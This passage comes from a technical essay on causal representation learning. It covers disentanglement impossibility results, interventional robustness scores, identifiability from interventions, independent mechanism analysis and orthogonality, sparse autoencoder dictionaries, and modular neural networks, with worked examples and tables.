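Schölkopf and colleagues observe that much work on disentanglement looks for statistically independent factors. This is the special case where the causal graph has no arrows. They give the example of a fork and a knife, which tend to appear together but which a good representation should treat as separate. The ICM principle therefore supports giving each causal variable its own part of the representation, but not forcing those parts to be uncorrelated.

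### Why observations alone are not enough

Locatello and colleagues prove that, even when the factors are independent, a learner cannot recover them by searching for independent coordinates unless we make further assumptions about the models and the data.

Their proof constructs a second set of coordinates that mixes all the factors but has exactly the same distribution as they do. It transforms each factor to follow a standard bell curve, rotates the result and reverses the transformation. Rotating independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve doesn't change their joint distribution, so the new coordinates are independent too.

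For example, suppose an object's brightness and size each range evenly from 0 to 1, and we rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees. The table shows what happens when brightness increases and size stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, size | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.50 |
| Converted to bell curves | 0, 0 | 0.99, 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Converted back | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.76 |

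Changing only the brightness changes both new coordinates. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same frequencies, so images alone can't determine which pair of coordinates generated them. A learned representation that is disentangled with respect to one pair is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem covers independent factors, and Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. A well-chosen method could still succeed in practice if real data has structure it can exploit. The experiments tested whether existing methods exploited such structure.

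Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 variational autoencoders, networks that here compressed each image into ten coordinates and reconstructed the image from them. They compared six methods, each of which adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained a model for every combination of method, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The images were mostly synthetic, so the researchers knew the true factors and could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

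The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

Someone without labels for the true factors would also need a way to recognise a good model. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the settings that scored best on one labelled dataset would work on another. When they used the same measure on both datasets, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials. When the measure changed too, the figure fell to 54.9%. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the study, reports that the measures do not always reflect the same notion of disentanglement.

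The methods did not reliably produce even statistically independent coordinates. Their encoders output a probability distribution for each image, and researchers usually use its mean as the representation. The penalties generally removed correlations between values sampled from these distributions, but the means stayed correlated for most methods.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for learning. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with a higher ratio. They advise caution in interpreting this result because the models had not reliably become disentangled. The test also took place within a single environment, so it doesn't show whether a modular representation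 adapts faster after one mechanism changes, the benefit the ICM principle predicts.

### Disentanglement as a property of the causal process

Suter and colleagues start from the process that generates the data instead of the learned coordinates. They call a causal process disentangled if the factors behind the observations do not cause each other, although they may share causes. With C for the shared causes, the process is

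C := N_C

Sᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ)

X := G(S₁, …, S_K, N_X)

where the parents PAᵢ of each factor all belong to C, and the noise terms are independent. The printed objects fit this definition, with the choice of printer as C. Seeing that an object is red raises the probability that it is a cube from 0.5 to 0.82, but painting it red leaves the probability at 0.5.

The definition is narrower than the ICM principle. Altitude and temperature have independent mechanisms, but they don't form a disentangled process in this sense, because one causes the other.

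Suter and colleagues use the definition to build an interventional robustness score for a coordinate and the factor it is supposed to represent. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the factor to some value and find the average reading of the coordinate.
2. Keep the factor there, set the other factors to every possible combination of values, and record the largest departure from that average.
3. Repeat for the factor's other values and average the results, weighted by how often each value occurs.
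4. Divide by the coordinate's largest departure from its overall average when all the factors can vary, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means that the other factors never disturb the coordinate.

Suppose we code shape as +1 for cubes and −1 for balls, and colour as +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a network has the coordinate "shape + ½ × colour". If we set the shape to cube, the coordinate's average value is 1, because half the objects are red. Setting the colour to red or blue then changes the value to 1.5 or 0.5, a departure of 0.5 from the average. The departure is the same if we set the shape to ball. With nothing fixed, the average is 0 and the largest departure is 1.5. The score is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67.

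Most of the cubes the printers made are red, so averaging over them would give 1.32 instead of 1 and mix the effect of shape with that of color. Suter and colleagues can still estimate the score from ordinary data by reweighting the examples to correct for such correlations. This requires labels for the true factors and the assumption that the factors do not cause each other.

They compared five methods on images of simple shapes that varied in form, size, orientation and position. The second score in the table is older and is based on how exclusively each coordinate helps predict a single factor.

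| Method | Interventional robustness | Prediction-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 |

β-TCVAE comes first on one score and last on the other. Suter and colleagues explain its low prediction-based score by its few active coordinates and by its tuning, which had left out form as a factor.

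One coordinate of the DIP-VAE model shows more clearly that the scores measure different things. It tracked size closely and ranked in the top 18% of the 50 coordinates on the prediction-based score, but in the bottom 4% on robustness. Moving or rotating a shape without changing its size could change the coordinate's value considerably. The older scores compare one coordinate with one factor at a time, so they can miss rare effects and the combined effect of several factors.

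The robustness score measures how the representation changes when the world changes. Steering instead means changing the representation and observing the output. A robust coordinate reliably tracks its factor, but overwriting it could still have side effects.

### How interventions identify the factors

Data from more than one environment can rule out the rotated coordinates. Suppose brightness and size both follow standard bell curves, and a stronger lamp raises the average brightness by 1 in a second set of images. Only one average changes in the true coordinates, but both change by about 0.71 after the 45-degree rotation. If we assume that only one mechanism changes in each new dataset, we can reject the rotated coordinates.

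von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, turn this idea into a theorem that allows almost any mixing function and any mechanisms. For two causal variables, it requires three datasets: one without interventions and one with an intervention on each variable. The learner knows which dataset has no intervention, but not which variable changed in the other two. The main conditions are:

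- The same smooth, invertible mixing function produces every dataset.
- Influences along different causal paths do not cancel out, as they do in the thermostat example.
- Each intervention is perfect, which means that it cuts the variable off from its parents, although the variable may remain random.
- The intervention changes the variable's distribution everywhere, not just over part of its range.
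- The original mechanisms and the interventions are not fine-tuned to each other.

Under these conditions, any candidate that satisfies the same assumptions and reproduces all three datasets has the correct variables and causal graph, except that the variables may be reordered and each may be rescaled, possibly nonlinearly.

The central step of the proof is short. Let v₁ and v₂ be the true variables, with v₁ as the possible cause of v₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the coordinates of a candidate. Suppose the candidate assigns the interventions to the right variables. Divide the probability density of the dataset in which v₁ changed by the density of the dataset without interventions. The mechanism of v₂ is the same in both, so it cancels, and so does the effect of the mixing function. What remains is

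q̃₁(z₁) / q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(v₁) / p₁(v₁)

Here p₁ is the original density of v₁, p̃₁ is its density after the intervention, and q₁ and q̃₁ are the candidate's versions of these densities. If the intervention moves a standard bell curve from an average of 0 to an average of 1, the right-hand side equals exp(v₁ − ½), which is different for every value of v₁. The left-hand side depends only on z₁, so v₁ also depends only on z₁, and the candidate cannot have mixed the two variables in z₁. The cancellation works because changing one mechanism left the other unchanged, which is the influence requirement of the ICM principle.

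A candidate could also assign the interventions to the wrong variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need the condition against fine-tuning to exclude this case. They compare this condition to the ICM principle because it rules out coincidences between mechanisms, but the condition also covers the new mechanisms that the interventions introduce.

The weather station example shows why the interventions have to be perfect. One candidate replaces temperature with its deviation from the value expected at that altitude. If an intervention only makes temperatures more variable around their expected values, altitude and deviation explain the new data just as well as altitude and temperature. An intervention that sets the temperature without regard to altitude excludes this candidate, because the deviation would then depend on altitude, and a perfect intervention on the deviation could not produce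 that dependence.

For more than two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each variable, so ten variables would need at least 20 datasets. The learner must know the number of variables and which pairs of datasets share a target, but not what the target is. It no longer needs a dataset without interventions.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) requires only one intervention per variable, plus a dataset without interventions, but assumes that the variables affect each other linearly, with Gaussian noise. The mixing function can still be almost any smooth function that never maps two different causal states to the same observation.

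| Result | Assumption about the causal variables | Interventions per variable | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | No fixed form | One perfect | Variables, up to order and any smooth invertible rescaling, and the graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of variables | No fixed form | Two different perfect ones | The same |
| Buchholz and colleagues, perfect interventions | Linear with bell-curve noise | One perfect | Variables, up to order and linear scale, and the graph |
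| Buchholz and colleagues, imperfect interventions | Linear with bell-curve noise | One that changes more than the noise | Only which variables are ancestors of which |

The last row is a serious limit for natural data, because a change of policy or climate often weakens a causal influence without removing it. The theorem then recovers neither the variables nor the full graph, even when the mixing function is linear, as Buchholz and colleagues point out.

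Other results relax different assumptions. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) recovers the causal graph in certain models without knowing the number of hidden variables, using at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows one intervention to change several variables, but requires linear mixing and interventions that set variables to constants.

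Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their two-variable theorem on 50 simulated systems. They fitted one model with the correct graph and intervention targets and others with incorrect ones. The correct model fitted new data best in most cases, and only that model approximately recovered the true variables. The simulated observations had only two dimensions, so the experiment provides little evidence about images or text.

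Because the scale of each variable remains undetermined, a learner might recover temperature on an unknown, unevenly spaced scale. It could not then predict by how many degrees an intervention would change the temperature. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of how strongly one variable influences another is the same in every permitted solution.

### From the data's factors to a trained network

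These theorems concern which explanations fit the data, so they apply to a network only if its representation is one of those explanations. Such an explanation has to reproduce every dataset, with a single mechanism changing in each. Ordinary language-model training does not require this, because it pools text from many sources without recording which mechanism differs between them. Buchholz and colleagues make the general point that the representations of modern generative models are not necessarily related to the true process behind the data.

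Varied data may still push a network towards causal variables. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that a representation built on unstable correlations needs more and more exceptions as environments change, so a learner with limited resources does better with stable relationships. They expect those relationships to match causal mechanisms only if the changes in the environment resemble a rich set of interventions and the world is roughly modular. Their argument is a theoretical proposal, not an identifiability theorem, and whether ordinary text varies enough in the right ways is an empirical question.

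Superposition creates another difficulty if we treat a language model's activations as the observations X. The theorems require different combinations of factors to produce different activations. With the three directions in the plane, however, equal amounts of all three features give the same activation as none. If features are sparse, the inputs that actually occur might never produce such overlaps, but that is an extra assumption.

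Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* that identifiability makes isolated interventions on causal variables possible. This is plausible for a generative model whose decoder turns the identified variables back into observations, because editing one variable then amounts to changing one input of the true mixing function. The later layers of a language model need not act as such a decoder. A probe might recover a factor perfectly from an activation even though those layers combine the factor with others or ignore it.

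The theorems also don't require the factors to lie in orthogonal directions. Any invertible linear mixture, including the earlier example of two features 60 degrees apart, meets the theorems' conditions on the mixing function.

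## Orthogonality as a form of mechanism independence

The identifiability theorems do not justify orthogonality, so the justification has to come from elsewhere. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) offers a reason. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) applies the idea behind the ICM principle inside a single mechanism. If several causes act on the same observations and their influences are not tuned to each other, IMA models those influences as orthogonal vectors.

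### Voices at a cocktail party

Several people talk at once at a party, and microphones around the room record mixtures of their voices. Blind source separation is the task of recovering each voice from the recordings alone. With n voices s = (s₁, …, sₙ) and n microphones, the recordings are x = f(s), where f is a smooth, invertible mixing function.

The classic method, independent component analysis (ICA), unmixes the recordings so that the recovered components are statistically independent. If f is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, this recovers the sources up to order and scale. If f is nonlinear, the components may be independent and still be mixtures of the true sources.

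The ICM principle implies that what people say at the party has nothing to do with the acoustics of the room. Gresele and colleagues add that the speakers' positions are not tuned to the room, to the microphones or to each other. They represent the influence of speaker i by the vector ∂f/∂sᵢ, which lists how much each recording changes when that speaker's signal changes slightly. These vectors are the columns of the Jacobian J, the matrix of all the partial derivatives of f. The IMA principle requires that, for every s,

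log |det J(s)| = log ‖∂f/∂s₁(s)‖ + … + log ‖∂f/∂sₙ(s)‖

The determinant measures the volume of the slanted box that has the columns as its edges. The product of the columns' lengths is the volume of a right-angled box with edges of the same lengths. The two volumes are equal only if the columns are orthogonal. The IMA contrast measures the difference:

c = log ‖∂f/∂s₁‖ + … + log ‖∂f/∂sₙ‖ − log |det J|

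It is zero when the columns of J are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For two columns of length 1, |det J| is the sine of the angle between them.

| Angle between the columns | Volume, \|det J\| | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Averaging c over the sources gives the contrast of a whole solution. This contrast stays the same if we reorder the sources or rescale each one, even nonlinearly. That is convenient because no method can determine the order or scale of the sources from independence alone.

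IMA allows strongly nonlinear mixing. Suppose the sources are a ship's distance r and bearing θ, and the observations are its map coordinates, r cos θ and r sin θ. Increasing the distance moves the ship outwards and changing the bearing moves it sideways, so the two influences are always at right angles. The two influences have lengths 1 and r, and the Jacobian determinant is r, so the contrast is log 1 + log r − log r = 0.

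### False solutions

The Darmois construction turns any data with a smooth distribution into independent components. Applied to the weather stations of Country 1, it first replaces each station's altitude with the share of stations at or below that altitude. It then replaces the temperature with the share of stations *at the same altitude* that are no warmer. A station at 1,000 metres and 8 °C gets 0.84 for both. The new coordinates are each uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, although altitude and temperature are dependent. Starting with temperature instead gives a different pair of independent coordinates, so we cannot use independence to determine which pair, if either, is right.

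The other standard counterexample is the rotation that Locatello and colleagues used in their proof.

Gresele and colleagues show that IGCI, the earlier test of whether a cause's density is related to the slope of its mechanism, does not rule out the Darmois construction. This construction always produces uniform components, and every mechanism passes the test when the density is uniform, because a flat density cannot concentrate where the function is steep. IGCI works when the cause is observed, but here the learner chooses the distribution of the supposed causes.

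The contrast does better because it depends only on the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive contrast if at least two of the observations are dependent. Their proof for rotations requires a conformal (angle-preserving) mixing function, at least one non-Gaussian source, and a rotation that does more than map the source axes onto one another.

The brightness and size example illustrates the second proof. Suppose the true influences of brightness and size are orthogonal and equally long. The influences of the coordinates rotated by 45° are also orthogonal for an image with brightness and size both at 0.5, but they are 63° apart for an image with brightness 0.84 and size 0.5, which gives a contrast of 0.12. The average contrast over all images is therefore positive.

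| Candidate solution | Independent components | Passes IGCI | Passes IMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sources with orthogonal influences, rescaled to be uniform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darmois construction | Yes | Yes | No, if the observations are dependent |
| Rotation of uniform sources behind a conformal mixing | Yes | Yes | No, unless the rotation only reorders or flips the sources |

IMA does not exclude every false solution. With a suitable distribution of distances, the ship's two map coordinates are independent and normally distributed. The map coordinates are then independent sources with zero contrast, just as distance and bearing are, and the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

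*Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) reports two results on how far orthogonality helps identify the sources, both proved by Simon Buchholz, Michel Besserve and Bernhard Schölkopf in 2022. Conformal mixing functions are identifiable, and the wider class that satisfies IMA is locally identifiable. Roughly, local identifiability rules out false solutions that a small continuous change to the true one could reach, but distant ones may remain. Ghosh and colleagues still described full identifiability as an open question.

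### Recovering sources in simulations

Gresele and colleagues tested the contrast on uniform sources and randomly chosen conformal mixing functions, which satisfy IMA exactly. They trained networks to learn the Darmois solution for 1,000 mixtures of two sources, and the solution's contrast was clearly above zero every time. They repeated the test with several larger numbers of sources, up to ten, using 50 random mixtures for each, and got the same result.

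They then trained models to maximise the likelihood of the data minus λ times the contrast, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained 50 models for each combination of λ (0, 0.5 or 1) and number of sources (five or seven). Most models fitted the data well whatever the value of λ, but those trained with the penalty recovered the true sources better. A good fit was therefore weak evidence that a model had found the right sources. Results differed little between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

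Real mixing functions are unlikely to have exactly orthogonal influences. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the conformal functions with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers. Each added layer moved the true mixing function further from orthogonality. With five sources, the Darmois solution still had a higher contrast than the true mixing function up to about 10 to 12 layers, after which the contrast no longer distinguished the two. The penalty improved recovery of the sources most clearly in shallower networks. Beyond about ten layers, results with and without the penalty overlapped, although the average was still higher with it. Standard penalties on the size of the model's weights did not bring the same benefit.

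This robustness depends partly on generating the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, which favours IMA. With uniformly random weights, as in some earlier work on nonlinear ICA, the true and false solutions were harder to separate.

Sliwa and colleagues also found that training without the penalty moved models away from orthogonality. For two sources, where a and b are the columns of the Jacobian and θ is the angle between them, the objective at one data point is

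log p(y) − log ‖a‖ − log ‖b‖ − (1 − λ) log |sin θ|

Here p(y) is the density of the recovered sources. With λ = 0, the last term increases as the columns become closer to parallel, and it increases fastest when the angle between them is already small. With λ = 1, that term disappears. Models that fit the data optimally all have the same |det J|, which is the area of the parallelogram the columns span. For a fixed area, the product of the column lengths is smallest at a right angle, so the remaining terms favour orthogonality. In the experiments, the contrast grew during training without the penalty, even as the fit improved, and grew much less with the penalty.

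Both studies used small problems, and neither tested a language model. The computation the penalty requires grows with the cube of the number of sources, and Gresele and colleagues needed about six hours to train a model with seven sources.

### From untuned influences to right angles

The ICM principle does not imply that influences nobody has tuned to each other must be orthogonal, because it places no restriction on how several causes combine within one mechanism. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge that they use "mechanism" more broadly than usual, to mean any process by which a cause influences its effects.

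The argument for orthogonality is that the direction of each influence might be random, independent of the others and equally likely to point any way. In a space with many dimensions, two such directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's residual stream, the angle between them is usually within about 2 degrees of a right angle.

Small overlaps add up, however. The table gives the average contrast for directions drawn uniformly at random.

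| Dimensions | Number of directions | Average contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 2,304 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 2,304 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 2,304 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 2,304 | 2,304 | About 1,150 |

With as many directions as dimensions, the average is roughly half the number of dimensions, even though almost every pair is nearly orthogonal. The original version of IMA assumes equal numbers of sources and observations, so random directions would not satisfy it.

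Ghosh and colleagues fix this by allowing more observations than sources. With m observations and d sources, J is no longer square, and they replace log |det J| with ½ log det(JᵀJ), which again measures the volume between the columns. If m is much larger than d and the directions are random, then

P(contrast ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²)

where κ is a positive constant (if the right-hand side is negative, the bound is simply zero). For a fixed tolerance δ, the guarantee requires m to grow somewhat faster than d². In 2,304 dimensions, d² reaches m at only 48 sources.

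The result extends to nonlinear functions built by joining randomly chosen linear pieces. These functions add up a separate contribution from each source, so no source can change another's influence. They therefore leave out interactions, such as one object hiding another.

The assumption that there is no preferred direction matters as much as the number of dimensions. Suppose there are no echoes or delays, and each microphone picks up each voice with a strength drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With thousands of microphones, the influences of any two speakers are then about 41° apart, because all their entries are positive. The influences are far from orthogonal even though nobody has tuned the speakers to each other.

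The contrast also depends on the units of measurement. In the weather-station model, each kilometre of altitude lowers the temperature by 6 degrees. If we treat the noise terms as the sources, their influences on altitude and temperature are (1, −6) and (0, 1), with a contrast of 1.81. Measuring altitude in metres changes the first vector to (1,000, −6) and reduces the contrast to about 0.00002, although the physics is the same. The contrast is easiest to interpret when all the observations share a natural scale, such as recordings from microphones of the same make or pixel values from a camera.

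The weather stations also provide a more direct counterexample. Altitude and temperature have independent mechanisms by construction, but the influences of the two noise terms aren't exactly orthogonal in any choice of units, because altitude noise affects both variables while temperature noise affects only temperature. The Darmois construction that starts with altitude recovers the correct noise terms here, up to scale, yet IMA rejects it. More generally, IMA is unsuitable where the observed variables cause each other. It fits better where hidden sources act on observed variables that don't affect each other, such as recordings from microphones in a room.

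Gresele and colleagues give an example in which tuning destroys orthogonality. The designers of a concert hall shape its acoustics so that the audience hears singers at different places on the stage equally well. This makes the singers' influences on the listeners similar, so the columns become more nearly parallel.

But tuning can also create right angles. For example, a sound engineer might move the microphones until the voices' influences are orthogonal. And if we know that two influences in a plane are exactly orthogonal, we can work out the line along which one lies from the direction of the other. We should expect a few directions chosen independently at random in a high-dimensional space to be nearly but not exactly orthogonal, with small random overlaps. Orthogonality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for influences to be untuned.

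Gresele and colleagues also connect IMA to interventions. They consider soft interventions that change the scale of each source, and measure the total effect on the observations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For independent sources, the total is a sum of one positive term per source. But this sum does not depend on orthogonality, because applying the same invertible function to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged. The total therefore equals the sum of the divergences for the individual sources, whatever the angles between their influences.

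### Other criteria for separate influences

Orthogonality is only one way to describe causes that act separately. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define a family of criteria based on how factors act on the observations, without assuming that the factors are statistically independent. A factor can have several coordinates, such as the position and colour of one object in an image. The main criteria are:

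- **Disjoint effects (Type D):** no observation responds to more than one factor. In an image, each object controls its own pixels, which rules out shadows, reflections and partial occlusion.
- **Mutual non-inclusion (Type M):** factors may affect some of the same observations, but the set that one coordinate affects never contains the set that a coordinate of another factor affects. An object visible only through its reflection in another object would violate this.
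- **Sparsity gap (Type S):** the Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries when its coordinates match the true factors, and any mixing of factors adds more.
- **No interaction (Type H₂):** the observations are a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. Higher-order versions allow limited interactions.

Matthes and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem for each criterion. If the true factors meet the criterion and cannot be split into smaller parts that also meet it, then a learned representation that reproduces the data and meets the criterion recovers the factors, up to order and a change of coordinates within each factor. The theorems also require smooth functions that are at least locally invertible, and the theorems for Types M and H₂ have further conditions. The factors may be correlated, so the theorems can apply to cases like the printed objects, whose shape and colour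 are dependent.

They mention orthogonal influences as a further criterion, Type O, but do not provide an identifiability theorem for it. Without assumptions about the distribution of the factors, orthogonality is too weak to identify them. If two factors are the coordinates of a point in a plane, any rotation of the axes gives another pair with orthogonal influences.

The criteria can disagree even for two factors with one coordinate each, as these Jacobian columns show:

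| Influences of the two factors | Angle | Disjoint effects | Mutual non-inclusion | Sparsity gap | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 90° | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 71° | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 90° | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, both factors affect both observations, but the two terms in the inner product cancel. Influences on disjoint sets of observations are always orthogonal, but orthogonal influences can also affect exactly the same observations.

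The sparsity gap is impractical to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute penalty that is large when several factors strongly affect the same observation. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data with two, three or five factors. The penalty worked well when few observations depended on more than one factor, but training became more likely to end in a poor solution as the overlap increased.

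Orthogonality has an advantage over disjoint effects, mutual non-inclusion and the sparsity gap in a language model's residual stream, because those criteria depend on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary there. Rotating the stream can make disjoint effects overlap, but it preserves all angles. However, we are equally free to stretch the stream, which changes the angles.

### The dictionary as a Jacobian

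An SAE's decoder, x̂ = Dz + b_D, has the same form as a linear mixing function, with the feature strengths z as sources and the activation as the observation. Its Jacobian with respect to z is the feature dictionary D for every z. The comparison below between IMA and SAEs is an inference from these formulas, and the theorems about IMA do not establish it.

For a few unit-length features with small overlaps, the IMA contrast is approximately half the sum of the squared inner products over all pairs. For two features at 60°, the approximation gives 0.125, close to the exact 0.14. Penalizing squared inner products, as Miller and colleagues do, therefore has nearly the same effect as the IMA penalty when the set of features is small.

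The resemblance does not hold for the full dictionary. Gemma's SAE has far more features than dimensions, so the columns of D are linearly dependent and the determinant of DᵀD is zero. This makes the contrast infinite, however small the individual overlaps are. The average squared inner product is still finite, and training can reduce it, though not to zero. One could instead compute the contrast for the 20 features active at a single token, which would average about 0.04 if their directions were random.

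If training penalizes overlap between features, their orthogonality is not evidence that the concepts have independent mechanisms in the world. In the argument from random directions, features are nearly orthogonal because their directions were chosen independently, whereas a penalty adjusts the features jointly to reduce their overlap. The resulting angles may still be useful for editing.

The observations in IMA are also the final output of the generative process, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation partway through a network. Feature directions that are orthogonal in that activation may not stay orthogonal in later layers. Suppose two features have the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the next layer doubles the first coordinate. Their influences on that layer's output are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53° apart.

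## Modules in neural networks, built in or found after training

The ICM principle is a postulate about nature, and a trained network is not a natural system. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the weights may end up tuned to each other like the parts of Cartwright's toaster, even when the network models a world with independent mechanisms.

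For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input x by a and the result by b, and we train it to output 6x. Gradient descent changes a by an amount proportional to b, and b by an amount proportional to a. With small steps, a² − b² stays constant during training, so a network that starts at a = b = 1 ends with both weights at about 2.45. We can calculate b from the final a as 6/a, which violates the information requirement. The influence requirement holds only until training resumes. If we overwrite a with 3, b stays at 2.45 and the network outputs 7.35x, but further training would change both weights until their product is 6 again.

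Weights become tuned to each other when they contribute to the same output, not simply because the same procedure trains them. Suppose the network has another pair of weights with its own input and target. The total error is the sum of the two pairs' errors, so plain gradient descent trains each pair independently of the other.

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) argue for building modules into the architecture of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Without built-in modules, the network would have to set (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero to keep k independent processes strictly apart. That is half of the connections for two processes and 90% for ten, and ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros.

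One argument for expecting networks to become modular is that the world is modular. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) points out that when tasks contain no information about each other, getting better at one does not help with another, which encourages specialisation. But sharing weights between tasks may do little harm to a large network trained on a fixed mixture of data. Faster adaptation, the main benefit that the ICM principle predicts, matters during training only if the environment changes then.

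Researchers can test this reply by disabling one part of a network and checking whether the rest still works, or by training the network on a new task and checking whether it keeps its old abilities. They can also replace one part's activations and check how the output changes.

### Experts that compete for data

Parascandolo and colleagues trained ten small networks, which they call experts, to undo ten distortions of handwritten digits. The distortions were shifts of four pixels in eight directions, inverted contrast and added noise. The experts received distorted images in random order, with no label identifying the distortion. A separate set of clean images showed what digits should look like but did not contain the originals of the distorted ones.

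For each distorted image, training works as follows:

1. Every expert produces its own corrected version.
2. Another network, the discriminator, scores how closely each version resembles a clean digit.
3. Gradient descent updates only the expert with the highest score.
4. The discriminator trains to tell clean digits from the experts' outputs.

An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise therefore trains on more of the noisy images and gets better still.

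In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one distortion. In the other three, one expert learned to undo two and another learned none. A classifier trained on clean digits recognised 40% of the distorted ones, but close to 99% after the experts had corrected them. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets. Applying three experts in turn restored letters with three distortions at once, although the researchers had to choose which three.

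A single network with about twice as many weights as all ten experts together learned only to invert contrast. Parascandolo and colleagues do not rule out that careful tuning would have helped it. They had first trained the experts to return images unchanged. Without this step, only one run in ten went reasonably well, because one expert could win images from many tasks early on and the others never caught up.

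This design avoids the joint-training problem by giving each expert its own weights and mostly its own data. Parascandolo and colleagues note that if each distortion came with a separate dataset, training a separate network on each could not make the networks depend on one another, even if they learned badly. Competition between the experts sorts mixed data into roughly such datasets. The task suited this method because each training image had only one distortion. Natural images combine many influences, such as lighting and position, so nobody could assign a whole image to just one of them.

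*Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) argues that competition between experts is not enough, because the discriminator cannot separate the mechanisms if the experts produce similar outputs. Its method trains the experts to produce orthogonal outputs, which forces them to differ. Because the method imposes this orthogonality, it is not evidence that independent mechanisms lead to orthogonal representations.

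### Modules that exchange information

The modules in the architecture of Goyal and colleagues take part in one computation and can share information. Each module has its own hidden state and its own weights. A time step has four stages:

1. Each module computes attention weights, which determine how much it takes from each part of the input. One of these parts is blank.
2. A fixed number of modules, those that put the least weight on the blank part, become active.
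3. The active modules update their states, each with its own weights. The inactive ones keep their states.
4. The active modules take in information from the states of all the modules, again through attention.

Goyal and colleagues tested a modular network on a task in which it receives ten digits, then a long run of blanks, and then has to reproduce the digits. They trained the networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. The modular network had a loss of 0.00, compared with 3.56 for a standard recurrent network with the same number of units and 0.54 for a transformer. When they removed communication between modules, the loss rose to between 0.56 and 5.0, depending on how many modules the network had and how many were active at each step. Modules with separate weights may still depend on each other's outputs, just as causal mechanisms can be independent while their variables affect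 each other.

The experiment most relevant to joint training used videos of moving digits. The network saw five frames and predicted the next 25 while the researchers disabled one module. If the modules were independent, the others should have kept working as before. They did when two of the four or five modules were active at each step, but when three or more were active, the modules had adapted to each other. Other networks, including standard recurrent networks and transformers, produced no meaningful output after similar interventions.

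Goyal and colleagues judged these results by looking at the predicted frames, so this is only rough evidence, but it supports the objection. Giving the modules separate weights did not keep them independent, because all the modules contributed to the same prediction. Limiting how many modules were active at once reduced the problem.

A module does not have to stay matched to one object either. In a test with bouncing balls, each module received only one horizontal strip of the image. Early in training, the active modules were usually those whose strips contained balls. This correlation weakened as the predictions improved, probably because a predictable ball does not need constant attention.

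### Modules in a language model

Some language models contain networks called experts. Mixtral, for example, sends each token through a few of its experts. Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* that Mixtral's experts did not specialise in particular domains. They designed an architecture meant to produce experts that do.

The system uses copies of LLaMA2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, each fine-tuned through a small set of extra weights. One copy acts as a router, which groups inputs by similarity and sends each group to one of two specialised modules. Another module, which is meant to learn what all domains have in common, processes every input. A shared final layer combines the outputs of the two active modules to predict the next token. A training penalty reduces the mutual information between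 these modules' final hidden states, so that each state reveals less about the other.

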